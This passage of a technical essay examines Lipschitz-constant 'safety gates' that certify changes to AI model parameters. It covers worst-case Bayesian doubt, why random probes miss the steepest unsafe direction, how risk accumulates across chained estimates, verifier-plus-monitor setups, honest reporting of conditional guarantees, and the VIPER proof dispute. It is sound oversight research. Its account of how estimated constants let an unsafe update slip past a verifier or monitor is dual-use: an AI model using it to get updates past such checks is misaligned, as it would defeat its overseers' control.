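(1 − x)·y + x.

An expert who is 99% confident in a failure probability of one in 100,000 gets a worst case of 1.001%, almost all of it from the 1% doubt. This belief doesn't support even a claim of one in 1,000, which would require the doubt to be below about 0.1%. Bishop and colleagues call this conservatism "very unforgiving", at least until there is extensive evidence of failure-free operation.

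For a Lipschitz certificate, y is zero because the ball contains no unsafe changes if the premise holds. The worst case is therefore x, the same limit as before.

This worst case assumes that if the constant is too low, every accepted change is unsafe, an assumption that tests can rule out. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how to combine a partly stated belief with test results. Their method considers every prior (a full description of someone's beliefs before the tests) that fits what the assessor has stated, updates each one on the tests, and reports the worst result.

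Suppose an issuer is 95% confident that the ball contains no unsafe changes and says nothing about how many there are otherwise. The issuer then tests 200 random changes, and all are safe. If many changes were unsafe, the tests would probably have found one. If very few are, the next change is unlikely to be among them. The worst case lies in between, and it depends on how many more changes the verifier will accept:

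| Future random changes | Worst-case share of unsafe changes | Chance that at least one is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| 200 | 0.35% | 1.3% |
| 20,000 | 0.02% | 4.7% |

The tests make the next change look very safe, but they barely reduce the original 5% over a long deployment. The worst-case share also differs from row to row, which illustrates Salako and Muhammad's point that a belief is conservative only relative to a particular claim.

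These figures are valid only if the tests and later changes are independent draws from the same distribution. Training updates are not independent draws, because each one starts where the last one ended. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can have a significant effect. The method can allow for such departures, as in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), but the assessor must then also state beliefs about the dependence.

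### What random tests miss

An issuer who doesn't want to state a prior belief can use the tests to calculate an upper limit on the share of changes that are unsafe. If that share is q, then n random changes are all safe with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of q at which this probability falls to 5%. It is 5.8% after 50 safe trials, the number that Scrivens ran inside the GPT-2 ball, and 1.5% after 200. Bishop and colleagues need 4,602 trials without a failure to show with 99% confidence that fewer than one case in 1,000 fails. They also assume that the check detects every failure and that the trials represent real use.

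For changes to a network's parameters, the second assumption is harder to meet. Random tests are likely to miss the steepest direction, as are the random probes used to estimate L. For a linear function with as many parameters as the GPT-2 experiment, using the largest slope found by 100 probes and a safety factor of 5 gives a radius about 28 times too large. A change of that length is unsafe only if the cosine of its angle to the steepest downward direction is above 1/28, and the chance of this for a random change is below 10⁻⁴². A billion random tests would almost certainly all pass, even though a change in the steepest downward direction becomes unsafe after 1/28 of the radius. So if L was estimated with random probes, passing random tests adds very little evidence that the estimate is high enough.

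An optimiser moves the parameters to improve performance rather than at random, and this can conflict with safety, for example if the fastest route to a target passes close to an obstacle. Suppose an update has a cosine of 0.1 with the steepest downward direction. This alignment is weak, but it is 38 times that of a typical random change. In the linear example, the update becomes unsafe at 36% of the declared radius.

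### Searching for the steepest direction

An issuer should therefore deliberately look for the steepest direction. If the software can compute gradients, one calculation gives the direction in which the margin falls fastest at the centre. Otherwise the issuer can change each parameter in turn and measure the effect. For the 240-parameter robot controller, where checking all the scenarios takes 410 milliseconds, this would take less than two minutes.

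The search then takes a step in that direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats, staying inside the ball. It should also start from several other points, because the steepest slope may be far from the centre. *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* lists the lack of such adversarial analysis among its limitations.

An unsafe change inside the ball shows that the declared radius is too large, and a slope above m/r shows that the argument for the radius fails.

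A search that finds neither proves nothing, but it should reduce the issuer's doubt if such searches usually succeed when there is something to find. Let x be the doubt before the search and s the chance that the search exposes a constant that is too low. After a search that finds nothing, the doubt is

x(1 − s) / (1 − xs).

With x = 5% and s = 80%, the doubt falls to about 1%. The issuer can estimate s by running the search on systems whose constants are known, or by planting steep directions in copies of the real system. The measured success rate may not hold for other kinds of steep regions.

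### Using an estimate repeatedly

All uses of one ball depend on the same premise, that its Lipschitz constant is not too low. If there is a 5% chance that the constant is too low, the chance of ever accepting an unsafe change is at most 5%, whether the verifier accepts ten changes or ten million. Within that limit, heavier use makes it more likely that a false premise leads to harm.

Each time the issuer moves to a new ball and estimates a new constant, there is a new premise. If an issuer does this 42 times, with a 1% chance of error each time and independent errors, the chance that at least one constant is too low is

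1 − 0.99⁴² = 34%.

To keep the total at 1%, each constant could have a chance of error of only about 0.024%.

The errors may well not be independent, because the same method produces all the estimates. In the extreme case, a weakness in the method makes either all 42 constants too low or none of them. The chance of any error is then only 1%, but an error would void the guarantee for all 42 balls at once. An issuer who doesn't know how the errors are related can claim only that the chance of at least one error is at most 42%.

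The Qwen experiment in *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* moved to a new ball 42 times, but the preprint reports only one Lipschitz constant for the run. If the run used that constant throughout, its guarantee had only one premise, but a much stronger one, because the constant had to be high enough in every ball along the path.

### Comparison with a classifier's error rate

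Scrivens argues that a verifier's conditional zero error rate differs in kind from a classifier's small error rate. A classifier gate computes some features of a proposed change and accepts it if they look safe. Suppose that safe and unsafe changes overlap, meaning that whenever safe changes have a positive probability of producing feature values in a given set, unsafe changes do too. A classifier that never accepts an unsafe change then has zero probability of accepting a safe one.

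Scrivens also sets two conditions for a system that keeps improving itself. Over all steps, the chances of a false accept must add up to a finite total, and the chances of accepting a safe change must add up to infinity. No classifier can meet both if its false-accept rate has to fall at least as fast as 1/nᵖ, where n is the step number and p is greater than 1. Classifiers are also limited over finite runs. In one example, the safe and unsafe distributions are one standard deviation apart and the false-accept rates may total at most 1. Over a million steps, the best classifier's chances of accepting a safe change add up to about 87, compared with 500,000 for a verifier that accepts half of the safe changes.

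The verifier's zero false-accept rate depends on the Lipschitz constant, which Scrivens calls "a falsifiable engineering claim that strengthens monotonically with better estimation". This description has some merit. A single slope steeper than the constant can show that it is too low before anyone uses the ball, and a proof that L is at most m/r would remove the condition without making the verifier reject more changes. The risk also doesn't accumulate within one ball. A classifier that wrongly accepts each unsafe change with an independent 1% probability has a 63% chance of at least one false accept after 100 unsafe changes. For a ball whose constant has a 1% chance of being too low, that chance is still at most 1%.

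Better estimation doesn't always strengthen the claim. More samples can raise the steepest slope found but never lower it, and if a new slope is far above the earlier ones, the issuer should be less confident that the maximum is near. A classifier's error rate is also falsifiable, and more data can improve it.

The theorem also separates the two kinds of gate less sharply than Scrivens suggests. The ball verifier is itself a rule that accepts parameter vectors inside a ball. If the ball is safe and proposed changes sometimes land in it, safe and unsafe changes don't overlap there, so the theorem doesn't apply to a classifier that sees all the parameters. Such a classifier could in principle learn to accept exactly the ball. The theorem limits classifiers that see only a summary in which safe and unsafe changes look alike. The verifier's advantage is that it comes with a reason to believe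 the ball is safe, but that reason is incomplete when the Lipschitz constant is only estimated.

The most serious objection comes from Scrivens's first condition. If every new ball brings a 1% chance that its constant is too low, these chances add up without limit, so the argument no longer gives a finite total risk. With independent errors, the chance that every constant is high enough falls below 1% after 459 balls. The chance of error would have to shrink from one ball to the next. If it fell in proportion to 1/n² and added up to 1% in total, the 100th constant could have only a six in ten million chance of being too low. Samples can't support a figure that small without strong assumptions about the function.

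So the claim of a difference in kind is reasonable for one ball with one constant, but not for an endless chain of estimates. A chain of proven bounds accumulates less doubt because the same theorem and code support every ball. Doubt about them counts once, and only the risk of new mistakes, such as loading the wrong weights, adds up.

### Choosing between a proven and an estimated radius

An issuer may have to choose between a small radius from a proven bound and a much larger one from an estimate. The choice depends partly on whether something else will catch a mistake. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) analyses systems in which either of two channels can bring about a safe state. One channel is complex and fails on a random demand with probability p_A. The other is simple enough that it may be perfect, and p_B is the probability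 that it isn't. The system fails on a random demand with probability at most p_A × p_B, because it never fails if the simple channel is perfect, and otherwise it is at worst as likely to fail as the complex channel alone.

A verifier with a monitor fits this pattern if the monitor can stop an unsafe change in time. With a 5% doubt about the constant and a monitor that misses 10% of unsafe changes, the limit on failure is 0.5%. Littlewood and Rushby warn that an assessor's beliefs about the two probabilities are generally not independent. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, also addresses this difficulty. Suppose the verifier and the monitor rely on the same model of the robot, which is equally likely to be good or bad. If the model is good, the doubt about the constant is 0.1% and the monitor misses 1% of unsafe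 changes. If it is bad, the figures are 9.9% and 19%. The averages are still 5% and 10%, but the limit on failure is 0.94%, nearly double.

An issuer can make the choice in five steps:

1. For each radius, calculate the required bound m/r and judge the chance that the true constant exceeds it. Include possible errors in the proof, and count every constant that will be estimated later.
2. Work out what the larger radius would save, for example in tests of changes that fall outside the smaller one.
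3. Estimate the average cost of an unsafe change. If the monitor catches it in time, this is the cost of reversing it, and otherwise it is the full harm. An alarm that comes after irreversible damage doesn't count as catching it.
4. Use the estimated radius only if the saving is greater than the extra chance of failure multiplied by this cost. If it isn't, try a smaller estimated radius, which has a higher required bound and so leaves less doubt.
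5. If no saving could justify the harm, rule out the estimate. Then ask whether the doubt about the proof is acceptable. If it isn't, find an independent second argument or check every change in full.

Suppose a factory plans 200 updates to a robot arm's controller, and each update outside the certified ball needs a $50 physical test. The proven ball covers 10 of the updates and the estimated ball covers 160, so using the estimate saves 150 tests, or $7,500. The issuer thinks there is a 5% chance that the estimated constant is too low and a 0.3% chance that the proof contains a harmful error. Suppose also that either mistake leads to one unsafe update, which costs $2,000 to reverse if the monitor catches it and $1 million if it doesn't.

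With a monitor that catches 95% of unsafe updates, the average cost of one is 0.95 × $2,000 + 0.05 × $1,000,000, or $51,900. The estimate adds 4.7 percentage points to the chance of paying it, so the extra expected cost is about $2,400. This is less than the saving, but the answer changes if the monitor is worse or the issuer needs more estimates:

| Situation | Extra expected cost of the estimate | Better choice |
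|---|---|---|
| Monitor catches 95% | $2,400 | Estimated radius |
| Monitor catches 80% | $9,500 | Proven radius |
| No monitor | $47,000 | Proven radius |
| Monitor catches 95%, ten separate estimates | $25,800 | Proven radius |

The issuer needs to know only roughly how likely it is that the estimated constant is too low. With the 95% monitor and one constant, the estimated radius is the better choice as long as that chance is below about 15%. Without a monitor, the chance would have to be below about 1%. If a search that detects such an error 80% of the time found nothing, it would reduce a 5% chance only to about 1%.

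## Reporting the guarantee

Someone choosing between a proven and an estimated radius needs the certificate's report to include the required bound and the evidence about the true Lipschitz constant. Published certificates often leave out the required bound, and some mention only deep in the text that the constant is an estimate. A good report also lets another engineer repeat the calculation and check it for mistakes.

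### What the report should contain

The table below fills in nine items for two certificates. The estimated one is Scrivens's GPT-2 experiment. The proven one applies Preciado's method to a system small enough to check by hand:

x₁′ = −2x₁

x₂′ = −2x₂ + x₁x₂

The claim is that the distance between any two trajectories that start in the square with both coordinates between −1 and 1 shrinks at least as fast as exp(−0.5t). If we measure distance in the ordinary way, Preciado's matrix inequality reduces to

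x₁ − 3 + √(x₁² + x₂²) ≤ 0.

On a 7-by-7 grid, the left-hand side is at most −0.585, and every state in the square is within 0.2358 of a grid point. The entries of the matrix have derivatives of at most 2, 1 and 1, so the Lipschitz constant is at most √(2² + 1² + 1²), or 2.45. The left-hand side can therefore rise by at most 0.578 between grid points, which is less than the margin of 0.585, so it stays negative throughout the square.

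| Item | Proven bound | Estimated constant |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Trajectories approach each other at a rate of at least 0.5 | Perplexity on one held-out text set stays below 32.6 |
| Domain | Every state in the square | Changes shorter than 2.53 to the 147,456 trainable parameters of one fine-tuned model |
| Model and arithmetic | The two equations, in real numbers; all results rounded so as to make acceptance harder | GPT-2 as run; number format and hardware not given with the experiment |
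| Margin | 0.585, the smallest over 49 grid points | 16.31, from evaluating the unchanged model |
| Constant, norm and region | At most 2.45, Euclidean, whole square | 0.168, Euclidean, probed at distances from 0.005 to 2.53 |
| Source of the constant | Derived from bounds on the matrix entries' derivatives | Estimated: 100 random probes, steepest slope 0.034, safety factor 5 |
| Required bound | 2.48 | 6.45 |
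| Attempts to refute it | Exact slope calculated by hand; it never exceeds 2 | 50 random changes, all safe; no directed search reported |
| If the premise fails | If the real system doesn't follow these equations, its trajectories may move apart | The verifier may accept a model above the limit without evaluating it |

A report needs to state exactly which property is guaranteed, because readers will otherwise supply their own meaning of "safe". The main Reacher test in *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* counts a robot-arm controller as safe if its average reward is at least −20. A reader who sees "zero false accepts" for a robot arm will probably think of collisions, which this test doesn't measure.

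The region matters because a constant that fits inside the ball may be far too low outside it. Scrivens also tried 100 random changes outside the GPT-2 ball, and 8 were unsafe, meaning that each raised perplexity by at least 16.31. If any of those 8 was shorter than 97, perplexity rose along it by more than 0.168 per unit on average, and the estimate is too low for a region that includes it. Scrivens doesn't give their lengths, except to say that all were longer than 1.5 times the radius, which makes them longer than about 3.8.

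An issuer should report the steepest slope and the safety factor separately, because their product can look like independent support for the certificate. For one Reacher ball, Scrivens lists a margin of 1.59, a constant of 15.75 and a radius of 0.101. The required bound is 1.59/0.101, or 15.7, which matches the constant only because Scrivens divided the margin by the constant to get the radius. Comparing the required bound with the steepest slope the probes found is more informative. That slope was 6.3, which is the constant divided by the safety factor of 2.5.

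Any guarantee about the running model has to allow for rounding. The Qwen experiment stored the frozen weights in 4 bits and used bfloat16, a number format that keeps between two and three decimal digits. Scrivens gives these details in an appendix, where they are easy to miss.

The report should also state, as Preciado does, that a rejection can be inconclusive. Otherwise a reader may assume that every system the verifier rejects is dangerous.

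### Rewriting common claims

"Zero false accepts" can mean that a theorem rules them out or that none occurred in some number of trials. A reader can't tell which is meant or, if it is a theorem, what the theorem assumes. The table gives alternative wordings that an issuer could defend.

| System | Published wording | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | False accept rate: 0 | No false accept if L is at most 6.45; our estimate is 0.168, from 100 random probes |
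| HalfCheetah, a simulated runner | "soundness 50/50 = 100%" | All 50 random changes that we tested inside the ball were safe |
| Reacher, ten chained balls | "δ = 0 throughout" | We found no false accepts. The guarantee for each ball depends on an estimated constant, set at 2.5 times the steepest sampled slope |
| Electric railways | The method "ensures the Lyapunov conditions between mesh points" | The condition holds between mesh points if its slope is at most L_V(1 + L_f). We estimated both constants and have not proven that this formula bounds the slope |

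The HalfCheetah wording misuses "sound". A verifier is either sound or not, and a percentage of successful tests is a pass rate. In the Reacher test with obstacles, the verifier averaged 1.4 false accepts per 400 checks across seeds. It is unsound by Scrivens's own definition because it accepted unsafe controllers, but treating soundness as a pass rate would make it 99.65% sound.

The railway claim comes from Liu and colleagues, who also call their check "deterministic". A deterministic check gives the same answer every time, even if its constant is too low. They write of "deriving Lipschitz constants" in the introduction and don't mention in the abstract or conclusion that the constants are estimates, so a reader learns this only in the method section.

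The condition belongs in the abstract and the results table because people quote from both. In the theory abstract, Scrivens calls the GPT-2 result "conditional" without naming the condition. The results table lists the false accept rate as 0, with the condition in the paragraph underneath.

The abstract of the companion preprint states the condition for Qwen but not for Reacher. It calls the guarantee unconditional for small networks, so a reader would naturally assume this includes Reacher, although Reacher's radii came from estimated constants. A scorecard near the end has a footnote that limits the guarantee to a fixed operating domain, but no footnote about the constants. The abstract also omits the false accepts in the obstacle test.

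Stating a condition in the abstract need not take much space. Preciado needs only one sentence there for the condition on paths between trajectories.

### The VIPER dispute

A dispute over a British microprocessor in the late 1980s shows what can happen when buyers are told that a design is proven but not the conditions of the proof. VIPER was a 32-bit chip for uses such as aircraft and nuclear plant control. Three researchers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a Ministry of Defence laboratory, created it so that its design could be mathematically proved correct. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes the dispute in *Knowing Machines*.

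The researchers described the chip at four levels of detail. The top level specified what each instruction should do, the next two broke this down into steps and components, and the lowest listed the logic gates. They planned to prove that each level correctly implemented the one above. At the end of 1986 they wrote that they had used formal methods to prove that the gate-level design met the specification, but they made clear in the same paper that part of the proof was unfinished.

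Companies began selling the VIPER chip and its software before anyone had finished the proof. The technical press reported that mathematicians had proved VIPER free of design faults. Charter Technologies, a small English firm, signed a contract in 1988 to sell the software tools and actively marketed VIPER.

Meanwhile, Avra Cohn at Cambridge was checking the upper levels with a computer. Her proof linking the top two levels took six person-months and more than a million steps of inference. Her attempt to link the top level to the third took over seven million more steps, and *Correctness properties of the Viper block model* (Cohn, 1988) describes that proof as "partially completed". Cohn had also begun to worry that words like "proof" and "verification" could give buyers a false sense of security. A proof can show that a design matches its specification, but not that the specification is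 what the designers wanted or that the physical chip matches the design.

The critical review came from a Texas company that NASA had commissioned to examine the proof. In *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, Brock and Hunt (1991) found insufficient evidence that the gate-level design had been proven correct. According to MacKenzie, they accepted only Cohn's link between the top two levels as a formal proof. For the lowest link, the designers had translated the description into another language, without proving the translation correct, and then relied on simulation.

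Brock and Hunt also found that the specification itself omitted some behaviours, so even a complete proof would not have covered them. VIPER was supposed to halt if the memory didn't respond in time, but the top-level specification left this out. It also didn't cover signed numbers, so a programmer couldn't use it to prove that the chip added two of them correctly.

The designers largely accepted the criticism. One of them, John Cullyer, wrote "agreed" repeatedly in the margins of a draft. John Kershaw, who led the project, conceded in a foreword to the published report that the proof was incomplete, but remained confident in the design. He also accepted Fetzer's point that nobody can strictly claim a proof of a physical device.

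Charter had lost money on VIPER, and in January 1991 it sued the Ministry of Defence in the High Court for compensation, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. The ministry vigorously contested this. Charter went into liquidation before the case could be heard, so no court ruled on what counts as a proof.

The lawsuit shows that a company can rely on the word "proven" when it decides what to sell, and that a caveat in a technical paper may not protect the people who made the claim. It doesn't show that the missing proof steps harmed anyone's system, because nobody had found a bug in the chips. VIPER also had commercial problems unrelated to the proof, since it was slow and buyers preferred processors they already knew.

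In *The fangs of the VIPER* (1991), MacKenzie saw the controversy as a fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means. Brock and Hunt's stricter usage is safer for public claims because someone buying a chip usually relies on the word alone. Defenders of the original claim could argue that most published mathematics isn't fully formal either, but mathematicians who accept an informal proof can read the argument. An accurate advertisement could have read: "A computer-checked proof links the top two levels of the design. Simulation and informal checks support the rest."

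Issuers of Lipschitz certificates make the same mistake if they call the deployed system "proven" safe because the formula for L has a proof.

### What standards ask about assumptions

Three months after Charter sued, the Ministry of Defence issued an interim standard for safety-critical software. MacKenzie reports that the standard favoured fully formal proof, along with many other measures, for the most crucial applications, but allowed exceptions.

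Scrivens cites two current standards, DO-178C for aircraft software and ISO 26262 for road vehicles, as precedents for a guarantee restricted to a defined domain. These precedents support the "domain" row of the report but not the use of an estimated constant, which may be too low even inside the domain.

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, is more relevant to the Lipschitz constant L. Under DO-333, applicants should justify the soundness of each method and describe and justify the assumptions behind each analysis. The GPT-2 analysis assumes that L is at most 6.45. Until someone justifies that bound, the ball check doesn't qualify as a sound method.

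An issuer required only to list its assumptions can put "L is at most 6.45" next to "the compiler works correctly" without disclosing that the first was estimated from 100 random probes. The issuer should label each constant as derived or estimated, even where a standard doesn't require it.

This label fits naturally into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Engineers often draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation, which places each claim above the narrower claims or evidence that support it and has a separate symbol for assumptions. For the two-variable system, "L is at most 2.48" would be a claim with its derivation underneath. For GPT-2, "L is at most 6.45" would be more informative as a claim than as an assumption, which the argument takes as given. Engineers could then attach the probe results as evidence and record the possibility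 that random probes missed the steepest direction.

Some safety-case authors call such a recorded doubt a "defeater". It stays open until someone answers it, for example with a directed search or a proof. If a search finds nothing, the author should record how thorough the search was and how much doubt remains.

### One mandatory line

A practical objection is that few people read long lists of conditions. VIPER's designers, for example, disclosed that the proof was unfinished, but the press still called the chip proven. A nine-row table in an appendix could be overlooked in the same way.

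The full table is mainly for whoever has to check the certificate. Everyone else needs one line, which should appear wherever the claim does, including the abstract, the results table and any press release. For GPT-2 it would read:

"Every change shorter than 2.53 is safe if perplexity rises by at most 6.45 per unit of change. This limit is unproven. The steepest rise found in 100 random probes of 147,456 dimensions was 0.034."

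For the two-variable system:

"Trajectories converge throughout the square if the tested quantity changes by at most 2.48 per unit of distance. The proven bound on that rate is 2.45, for the stated equations in real arithmetic."

The line gives the required bound in the units of the measured quantity, so readers can spot a mistake before checking the mathematics. The preprint doesn't define the quantity that changes by at most 90.59 per unit in the Qwen experiment, so Scrivens would have to name it to write such a line.

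The line uses the steepest slope found rather than the estimate, so an issuer can't make the evidence look stronger by choosing a larger safety factor. It also gives the number of dimensions, because 100 random probes are much weaker evidence in 147,456 dimensions than in two. If the issuer deliberately searched for steep directions, the line should describe that search instead of the random probes.

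A short line can still mislead readers who don't know how little random probes reveal in high dimensions, because they may find the gap between 0.034 and 6.45 more reassuring than they should. The word "UNPROVEN" comes before the numbers for this reason. An issuer who has a defensible probability that the premise is true can add it and the assumptions behind it.

Journals and customers could enforce the rule without judging the mathematics by treating any safety claim without the line as tested rather than proven. Issuers with a proof would lose nothing by complying, while those with an estimate would have to publish the number a critic needs to refute the estimate.
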